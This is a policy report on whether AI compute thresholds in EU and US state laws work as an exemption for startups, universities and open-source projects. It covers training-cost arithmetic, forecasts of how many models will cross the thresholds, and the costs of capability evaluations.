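# Compute thresholds as a safe harbor for small AI developers

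## What a compute threshold is and which duties depend on it

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which legal duties apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or its developer. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each written one into law. The compute exemption frees developers whose models stay below the threshold from most or all of the safety duties in these laws. Supporters say the exemption spares startups, universities and open-source projects from costly safety testing. Critics reply that small, specialised or cheaply trained models can also be dangerous, and that under the exemption nobody has to check whether they are.

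### Training compute and capability evaluations

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, which is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23.

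Legislators like compute as a measure partly because a developer must buy or rent chips before training, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use and whether the law will apply. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a yearly review of its definitions. The reviewers must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does fairly well on all three criteria.

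A compute threshold is a poor indicator of what a finished model can do. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, but the link is loose, and only a test can establish a particular model's capabilities. Such tests are called capability evaluations, and in this report the term mostly means tests of whether a model could help cause serious harm. Testers might ask the model expert questions about dangerous pathogens or have it try to break into a computer system. In a human uplift study, they compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

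Compute thresholds are usually defended as a first filter to be used with evaluations. The threshold is easy to apply and selects models for closer scrutiny, and evaluations are then used to assess whether those models are dangerous. Such a filter can fail by letting a dangerous model through untested (a false negative) or by catching a harmless model or a small developer (a false positive).

### What 10^26 FLOP costs

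FLOP totals mean little to most readers until they become money. Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, and cloud companies rent these out by the hour. The conversion goes like this:

GPU-hours = FLOP / (operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. The rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from each other. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, and with 3,600 seconds in an hour, one GPU-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 operations and costs $2.50 at the assumed rental price.

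| Training compute | GPU-hours | Rental cost | Chips needed to finish in about a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | $0.17 million | 100 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $17 million | 10,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $174 million | 100,000 |

A well-funded university laboratory could reach the threshold in the lowest row. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set the same threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Almost no one except large companies and the best-funded startups could reach the top figure.

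These figures cover rented compute for a single run and exclude failed runs, trial runs, staff and data. They also depend on the assumed utilisation and hourly price. The 10^26 run costs about $231 million at 30% utilisation and about $139 million at $2.00 an hour. Cheaper or faster chips lower the cost, so a fixed threshold catches more developers each year. According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models now exceed 10^26, while analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

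### Exemption is different from immunity

"Safe harbor" fits the compute exemption only loosely, because in law a safe harbor protects someone whom a rule covers, on condition that they do certain things. SB 53 contains a safe harbor in this sense. State officials may designate a federal standard for reporting safety incidents if it is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules for as long as it does so. If it fails to meet the standard, it has broken state law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, has a similar clause that covers the whole act, but only where the federal standard also requires independent audits.

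Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), goes much further. The version Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026 would exempt developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

A developer below a compute threshold has no declaration to file and no condition to meet, because the rule doesn't apply to it, but it gains no legal protection either. If its model helps someone cause harm, the victims can still sue under ordinary law. Both SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contain a clause that leaves all other legal obligations intact.

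### The duties above the line

The American laws mostly do not require companies to "evaluate" their models, though news coverage and lobbying material often describe them that way. The difference matters a great deal when estimating what the exemption is worth. The table shows the legal requirements as of late 2026.

| Law and threshold | Start | Testing | Publication | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
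| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | August 2025 | Required, including adversarial testing | Limited; test documentation goes to regulators | Not required by the Act |
| California SB 53, 10^26 FLOP | January 2026 | No prescribed test | Short report from all; safety framework and risk summaries above $500 million revenue | None |
| New York RAISE Act, 10^26 FLOP | January 1, 2027 | No prescribed test | As in California | None |
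| Illinois SB 315, 10^26 FLOP | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | No prescribed test | As in California | Yearly, above $500 million revenue |

The EU AI Act of 2024 has the lowest threshold and the only direct testing requirement. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must then evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider may contest the presumption, and the European Commission may also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power.

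Under the state laws, a "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a foundation model (a general model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and other modifications. A frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, giving the release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. A small company could write this report in an afternoon. The developer must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

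The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must summarise the assessments it made under that framework and their results. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* concludes that neither law explicitly mandates specific tests, which leaves it unclear how much testing a company must do to comply.

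The laws can require testing indirectly, because a large frontier developer must follow its own published framework. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. A developer must therefore run any evaluation its framework promises, but it can limit this duty by promising little. The penalties for failing to publish or report also apply only to large frontier developers, so a startup above 10^26 FLOP but below $500 million in revenue has duties with hardly any enforcement.

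Illinois adds a requirement for independent third-party audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, as the first state law to mandate them. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's publication and framework rules, and does not have to test the model itself. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to file a disclosure statement with the state and to protect whistleblowers begin on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

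The 10^26 figure may well spread. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act uses it too, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The debate over the exemption took its present form with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), sponsored by State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the covered models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

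Requiring both criteria favours small developers. At the prices used above, $100 million buys only about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a developer would reach the cost threshold first, and the compute threshold would determine whether the bill applied. If the price of an H100-hour fell below about $1.44, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover it. The cost criterion was meant to keep startups out of the bill's scope if computing became cheaper.

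SB 1047 required far more for the models it covered than the laws that followed. Before training began, the developer had to be able to shut the model down and had to adopt a written safety protocol. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill barred release if such a risk existed, and from 2026 it required a yearly independent audit.

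Startups and academics opposed the bill, although hardly any of them could have spent $100 million on a training run. The startup accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter against it, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that it would damage university research and open-source development. The bill could have affected these groups indirectly because the developer's testing also had to cover "derivatives", including versions that other people had modified. A company that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change, has little control over those versions. It might stop releasing such models, which would hurt startups and laboratories that build on them but aren't covered by the law themselves. The final text met part of this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled, but it still required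 testing of derivatives.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. Startups had the opposite concern, that duties written for large developers would reach small ones. If Newsom is right, the natural remedy is to test at least some small models, which is the burden the exemption exists to prevent.

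After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, according to the same committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 line, replaced the cost criterion with the revenue tier, and dropped the mandatory tests and audits. New York's RAISE Act originally paired 10^26 with a $100 million compute cost, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. Audits returned in an Illinois bill, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

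SB 53's findings include both the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and a warning that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. The yearly review, first due by January 1, 2027, is a weak safeguard against that possibility. Reviewers must keep the definitions focused on models at the frontier of AI development, so a dangerous model well behind the frontier would give them no reason to change the threshold. The law also covers only foundation models, so a specialised model of the kind that worried Newsom could fall outside it at any size.

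## How the threshold sorts startups, universities and open-source projects

California's legislators wanted to spare companies behind the frontier, and they used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify them. This works only if models below the threshold rarely need testing and the developers below it are the ones legislators meant to protect.

### The argument for a filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gave an early and detailed statement of the argument. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, made nearly the same case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which first appeared in 2024. The argument has four premises:

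- New dangerous capabilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute.
- A developer that can pay for so much training can also pay for testing.
- A developer knows its training compute before training starts.
- Regulators and other outsiders can check the figure cheaply.

If all four hold, supporters say, a compute threshold can serve as an initial filter, and only the models above it need testing.

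The premise about capabilities rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as developers add compute, data and parameters. Lower error usually brings better performance on real tasks, and the improvement is sometimes abrupt. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whose small versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Dangerous abilities could appear just as abruptly, so a regulator who wants to see them early should look at the largest models.

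Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute predicts error, error predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, each imperfectly. They also cite estimates that methods applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. In 2024 they expected that such methods would not let a model catch up with one trained on orders of magnitude more compute. That expectation matters a great deal, because a model that did catch up would still be below the threshold.

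Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for one run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. They assume an H100 at $1.80 an hour and, by implication, a utilisation of about 70%, so their figures are lower than the $17 million and $174 million calculated earlier. On either estimate, a developer above the states' threshold has had at least tens of millions of dollars to spend on a single run. Whether it can carry out the tests depends on what they cost and whether it employs anyone who can run them.

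The timing premise is the strongest of the four. A developer can work out a run's compute from its plan. For the usual design of language model, a common rule of thumb is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU's threshold and under the states'. A developer can estimate this before training, but it can't evaluate a model's capabilities until training is under way. If a law covered only models with dangerous capabilities, a developer would learn whether it was covered after spending the money on training.

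Outsiders can check a developer's compute total without seeing the model or its data, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. But there is no agreed standard for counting it. Heim and Koessler would include only the main pre-training run, while the EU and the states also count later work such as fine-tuning. The difference matters mostly to developers near the threshold, since the largest runs have grown four- or fivefold a year.

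Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that a crude measure should trigger duties that are cheap or reversible, such as notifying the government and evaluating the model. They argue that the safeguards a developer must keep should depend on what the evaluations find, and that the developer should be able to drop them if its model proves harmless. Heim and Koessler compare the threshold to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create, even though having that many users does not show that a platform is harmful.

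The four premises support testing the largest models first, but they are not enough to justify testing only those models. Exempting models below the threshold also requires that they be very unlikely to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler say outright that this is true of general-purpose models, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks. Both claims cover only the general-purpose models of their time, not specialised models, and would need rechecking as training methods improve.

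Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, uses the filter argument to defend startups. Newsom had asked whether the law should look at a system's actual risks, regardless of its size. The article replies that this would require expensive evaluations of every new model, which many startups could not afford, and thousands of tests on models that nobody expects to be dangerous. It concedes that testing everything might catch some dangerous models that a filter would miss, but considers the gain too small to justify the cost.

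This reply is convincing against a universal testing duty, but a legislature could also drop the duty or attach it to something other than compute. Transformer also assumes a threshold that rises slowly over time, so that only a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ever have to comply, but none of the state laws raises its 10^26 threshold automatically.

### Who is on which side

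Most AI startups train nothing near the threshold. Many build an application on another company's model. Others download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, training it a little further on data from their own field. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), says in the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that the average startup in its portfolio that develops a model fine-tunes an open-weight one. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute of the original run, and 14% in the largest case they know of, leaving aside one small robotics model. A startup that adds 1% to a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 1/250 of the state threshold and costs about $700,000 at the earlier prices.

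A startup that fine-tunes an open model may lose its exemption if the law adds the original run's compute to the startup's own. If the open model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the startup would cross the state threshold with its first small training job. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning itself took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $52 million of compute. Anything less produced a "derivative", which the original developer had to test. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the law would cover far more companies if every fine-tuned version had to be measured and evaluated again.

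Startups that train large models from scratch are the most likely false positives. Inflection, a startup, was the first developer to officially report passing 10^25 FLOP with a model available in the EU. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, is the first model above 10^26 FLOP in the research institute Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. xAI was young, but it had billions of dollars in funding and was not a small business.

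Developers with less money are harder to sort. Appenzeller says in the a16z conversation that some startups have spent $100 million on training within their first 12 months, and that a few PhD students can sometimes raise that much. Spent entirely on one run, $100 million would buy well over the EU's threshold and a little more than half the states' threshold. But a developer also pays for data, experiments and failed attempts. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) estimate in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that as much as 90% of the true cost comes before the final run. At that ratio, the startup would have $10 million left for the final run, enough for 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under even the EU's threshold. A firm with the same ratio would have to spend about $1.7 billion in total to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the states' threshold.

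At current prices, the American threshold covers few small companies, and those it does cover face light requirements. The EU's threshold has no revenue tier, so a startup that crosses it must test its model. Any startups that a compute threshold burdens unfairly today are mostly those selling in Europe.

University groups are far below both thresholds. A $1 million grant spent entirely on rented chips buys about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a seventeenth of the EU threshold. Groups with free computing time on public machines are limited by the size of the machine instead. A thousand H100s running continuously for a year would reach 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a large academic consortium could in principle cross the EU threshold. Reaching 10^26 on the same machine would take nearly eight years.

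Volunteer open-source projects have even less compute. Suppose, generously, that each volunteer lends a home graphics card that sustains 2 × 10^13 operations a second, day and night, and that sending data between homes causes no losses. A thousand volunteers would produce about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 160,000 volunteers the same time. The practical worry for volunteers is whether the compute behind other people's models counts as theirs, since they often merge or further train released models and may have no record of that compute. As with fine-tuners, a rule that counts only the compute a project adds itself would exempt nearly all of these projects.

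Well-funded laboratories that release open-weight models are the hardest group to place. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses estimates that put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B above 10^25 FLOP, though Meta is not a startup. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) list the French company Mistral with xAI and Inflection as newcomers training models at the frontier. Frontier training runs then exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so Mistral's largest models were probably above the EU threshold.

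DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became known for strong models that needed comparatively little compute. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are least reliable for this sort of developer. Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's size and data, or from the hardware and training time, when the developer has disclosed them. Otherwise, it infers compute from benchmark scores. This method will tend to overestimate the compute used by a developer with unusually efficient methods, because its models score well on little compute.

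The public record for 2026 models is patchy because Epoch AI can show only models it has estimates for, and it relies on what companies disclose. A recent DeepSeek or Mistral model with no published figure could be above or below 10^26.

Exempting these laboratories also carries a risk, because no one can recall an open-weight model once it is public. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that open models may therefore deserve a lower threshold for at least some duties. That would narrow the exemption for the developers that startups and universities rely on.

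### Why a fixed line catches more developers each year

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will pass each threshold by the end of 2028. The table gives their median forecast, with the range covering the middle 90% of results in brackets. The first two counts are cumulative, while the last column counts only models released in that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
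|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

They began with the total compute available for AI work, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate averages two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one, a choice they call subjective. They assigned 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running finished models and to experiments.

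Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of each year's largest used roughly 90% of the compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the growth rate, the split between sizes and the largest run's share.

Every observed count from 2020 through 2023 fell inside Kumar and Manning's ranges, but they had used data from those years to set up the method. The 2024 figure is a better test because they left that year out of the fit. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and they found 24 in Epoch AI's data, although they had supplied the size of the year's largest run themselves. A separate projection by Epoch AI matches the earlier figure of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027, which is within the table's range of 12 to 38. The two projections draw on the same database,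 so they are not fully independent.

Both counts could be too low. The database includes only notable models, such as those with many citations, many users or a large training budget, so it misses more models well behind the frontier than near it. As the frontier advances, models near the 10^25 threshold fall further behind, so the database is likely to miss more of them. The counts could also be too high, because some of the models will never be on sale in Europe or America, and some generate images or video and may fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

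The last column hardly moves, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the largest run of the year takes 16% of all training compute, which is about the middle of the range Kumar and Manning assume. Suppose also that the average model within a factor of ten of it is 40% as large. These models share 90% of the compute, so their number is:

0.90 / (0.16 × 0.40) ≈ 14

Total compute does not appear in this formula. If the industry uses four times as much compute next year, the largest run also grows fourfold, the threshold rises with it, and about 14 new models again exceed it.

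A fixed threshold covers more new models each year as the largest training runs grow. A 10^26 FLOP threshold has one tenfold band of model sizes above it when the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, and two when the largest run is 10^28. Historically, each band has received about a tenth as much compute as the band above it, but its models were also about a tenth of the size, so the bands have held about the same number of models. Each tenfold increase in the largest run therefore adds about 14 to the number of models the law newly covers each year. At 4.1-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The forecast for a 10^25 threshold shows a similar rise, from about 22 new models in 2025 to 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

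These are counts of models, and one company may release several a year. Kumar and Manning still expect more developers to train at the largest scales, and falling prices will help them. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $174 million today would cost $87 million in about two years and $6 million in ten. By then the exemption would no longer cover many of the startups it covers now.

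A legislature could raise the threshold to keep small developers exempt, but it would be accepting more risk. As Heim and Koessler point out, cheaper chips do not make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP any safer. There is a good case for raising the threshold if such models turn out to be harmless, or if society gets better at coping with them. The case is much weaker if the only change is that more companies can afford to build them.

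A threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steady, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But developers would be less able to know before training whether they were covered, because that would depend on what a rival had just built, perhaps in secret. Kumar and Manning describe a version that reduces this problem, in which the regulator sets the threshold every three months from the largest existing model. A developer planning a long run would still have to guess where the threshold would be when the run ended. A model that needed testing this year could also be exempt in two years without having become any less dangerous. A relative threshold makes sense for finding new capabilities when they first appear, but it is poorly suited to known dangers. As Kumar and Manning note, the choice between a relative and an absolute threshold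 depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its distance to the frontier.

### The objection that the line measures the model

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups, has made the fullest case that compute thresholds fail startups. Appenzeller, who attends the startups' board meetings, and his co-author Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, have an interest in the outcome. They also see first-hand how such companies work, and part of their objection draws on that experience.

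Appenzeller and Perault's central point is that a compute threshold measures the model and is a poor guide to the size of the firm. In the a16z conversation, Appenzeller describes a typical AI startup as perhaps seven people, most of them with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. They spend a good part of their investors' money on computing, so their model may be large even though the company is tiny. Google or Meta can give an impact assessment to its lawyers, but he says writing one would be a major undertaking for the startup and would slow it down against competitors. He and Perault also want startups to be able to compete at the frontier, and an exemption for everyone behind the frontier doesn't help with that.

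This is a good reply to the premise that whoever can pay for training can pay for testing, because a company with money still needs time to build a compliance department. It applies less to the state laws now in force, which require very little of a startup with low revenue. The conversation also makes the thresholds sound lower than they are. Appenzeller uses 10^23 FLOP as an example, and Perault says this is the figure in the EU AI Act. The Act's figure is 10^25, which costs a hundred times as much to reach.

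Critics also argue that any fixed number soon becomes obsolete. Appenzeller calls such a number "a time bomb", because chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years and a single chip will eventually be able to do the whole job. A single chip is still far from reaching the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. One H100 at 40% utilisation would need almost 8,000 years, and a chip a thousand times faster would still need eight. The faster chip could pass the EU's lower threshold in under ten months, however. Long before one chip is enough, falling prices for rented compute would bring small companies over the thresholds, so the critics are right that fixed thresholds will come to cover smaller developers, even if it is too early to expect hobbyists to cross them at home.

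Appenzeller and Perault put the most weight on the problem of attribution. They point out that several companies may now train one model in turn, with one paying for pre-training, another for fine-tuning and a third for reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through feedback on its answers. Developers also merge parts of different models, or use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one. They give the example of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Meta's Llama. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, but that the total would be closer to $1 billion if it included all the research behind the model at both companies. A startup that builds on such a model often cannot find out what went into it, so it cannot tell whether the law applies.

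This is a serious drafting problem, but it doesn't make compute thresholds unworkable. One solution, found in SB 1047's rule for fine-tuned models, is to count only the compute each developer uses itself. The drawback is that a capable model stays below the threshold if its developer used little compute to build on someone else's work.

Appenzeller also doubts that size has much to do with danger. He says a small model trained on one subject can be good at that subject, and that powerful open models are available from China whatever American law requires. Large companies could also avoid a threshold by having another firm train a model abroad and taking back the result. He concludes that the law should punish harmful uses and leave development alone. Newsom made the same point about small specialised models in his veto message. It is hard to reconcile with the firm's wish to exempt small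 developers, because if danger doesn't follow size, there is no more reason to leave a small company's model untested than a large company's.

If there must be a threshold, Appenzeller and Perault would base it on revenue, because a company with substantial sales has a product in use and money for lawyers. A revenue threshold could still cover a company with very few employees. Appenzeller knows of one with only tens of employees that reached an annual revenue rate of $500 million about 15 months after it began selling.

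*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), from the working group that Newsom convened after his veto, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about thresholds based on developer size. It advises against using the customary measures of business size because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, and gives DeepSeek as its main example. It adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may themselves count as small by number of employees, while the same measures can cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

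They say compute should not be the only criterion and, if legislators use it at all, may work best as a first screen that is easy to apply. In principle they prefer to look at test results and how widely people use a model, but they acknowledge that evaluators have not agreed on which tests to trust, and that the developer of an open model may not know who is using it. They also doubt that companies can be left to decide whether a threshold covers them. An earlier New York rule on AI worked that way, and non-compliance was widespread. Compute does better only if someone outside the company, such as a cloud provider, reports the figures.

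The disagreement with Andreessen Horowitz is partly about aims. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose. They accept limits on headcount or revenue where the purpose is to encourage startups. Where the purpose is to stop people misusing a dangerous capability, they would sort developers by how their models perform on tests for that capability. SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold in an attempt to serve both purposes. California does not require a startup with $100 million in revenue and a model over the compute threshold to publish a safety framework. Andreessen Horowitz wants to protect companies like this, but the working group worries about small firms with influential models.

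## What capability testing costs a developer

Heim and Koessler assume that a developer who can pay for a large training run can also pay for testing. This is plausible at 10^26 FLOP, where the compute alone costs about $174 million. The exemption matters most to developers using far less compute, and how much it saves them depends on the price of the tests.

Each test question costs more to run on a large model, which does more arithmetic for every word it produces. Other costs are about the same for a model that took $100,000 to train as for one that took $100 million, because someone still has to write the questions, recruit volunteers, run a laboratory and document the results. These fixed compliance costs could favour larger firms, which have more sales to spread them over.

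### Question sets

The cheapest capability evaluation is a list of questions with known answers, which researchers call a static benchmark. The developer puts each question to the model and a program marks the answers. Running it costs:

cost = questions × tokens per question × price per token

The price per token is what a company charges for access to its model, or the cost of the chips when a developer tests its own. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) is a Hugging Face community article connected with the EvalEval Coalition, a group that collects AI test results in a shared format. It gives costs for HELM, a broad test that Stanford released in 2022. One pass through HELM's 42 scenarios cost between $85 and $10,926 for models with paid access. Open models took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours, or about $1,350 to $10,500 at $2.50 an hour.

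Much of that spending was unnecessary. Researchers who reanalysed HELM found that they could cut the compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, because a small share of the questions accounts for most of the difference between models. Another team cut a general-knowledge test from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated the full score to within about 2%. For safety testing, a developer usually needs the score more than the ranking, to judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level.

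Writing good questions for a capability test costs far more than running the test. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, cost $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, a biology research benchmark, cost $2.9 million. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives a lower range for benchmarks in general, from tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The builder pays this once, and later developers pay only to run the test. But if the questions are too hazardous to publish, a developer has to ask whoever holds them to run it.

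Question sets are most informative about weak models. SecureBio argues that when a model does badly despite a serious attempt to get good answers from it, testers can be more confident that it doesn't pose the corresponding risk. A high score is harder to interpret, and METR reports that OpenAI's o3 already beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. A small developer whose model does poorly may therefore need no test more expensive than a question set. But trying seriously to get good answers takes skilled work, because better prompts, extra tools or additional training can raise a score considerably.

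### Agent tasks

An agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it act, for example by running code or browsing the web. Agent tests measure whether the agent can finish a job, and one attempt may use hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The best public figures come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of nine models on nine benchmarks. The tests cost about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs, each a single attempt at one task, or about $1.84 per run and $4,400 per model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) later priced a somewhat larger set of results from the same leaderboard. The table gives that paper's figures for the cost of one pass through all the tasks in a benchmark.

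| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | Fixes software bugs | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published computations | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web search | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web | Uses websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SciCode | Writes scientific code | 65 | $67 | $625 |
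| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves programming contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |

The median costs add up to about $800 and the highest to about $7,600. A few expensive models pull the average up to $4,400, much more than a typical model costs to test. On one benchmark, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32, mostly because token prices differ. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

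The choice of scaffold also affects the cost of testing. Hugging Face describes one agent that spent $2,828 on GAIA and got 28.5% of the tasks right, while another spent $1,686 and got 57.6% right. A developer that picks a poor scaffold can pay more and also underestimate its own model.

The GAIA figures are also list prices without caching. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) finds that the same calls on a different agent task cost 4.6 times as much without caching as with it. If the saving were similar on GAIA, the most expensive pass would cost about $600.

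Setting up an agent benchmark is a fixed cost. Kapoor and colleagues report that setup could take a person-week before they built shared software that cut it to hours. They also spent a significant amount running one scaffold before discovering that it had leaked answers to the agent. Small developers can use the software for free, but they still need someone who can spot such errors.

Agent tests are much harder to shorten than question sets. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because very easy and very hard tasks reveal little about which agent is better. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. Hugging Face puts the saving at 2 to 3.5 times, compared with 100 to 200 times for static question sets. The shortened benchmarks ranked agents well, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90, but predicted actual scores much less reliably. They explained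 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest comparison, but 65% when the new agent used an unfamiliar scaffold. A test for dangerous capabilities depends on the score rather than the ranking, and a newly written test has no earlier results to show which tasks to keep.

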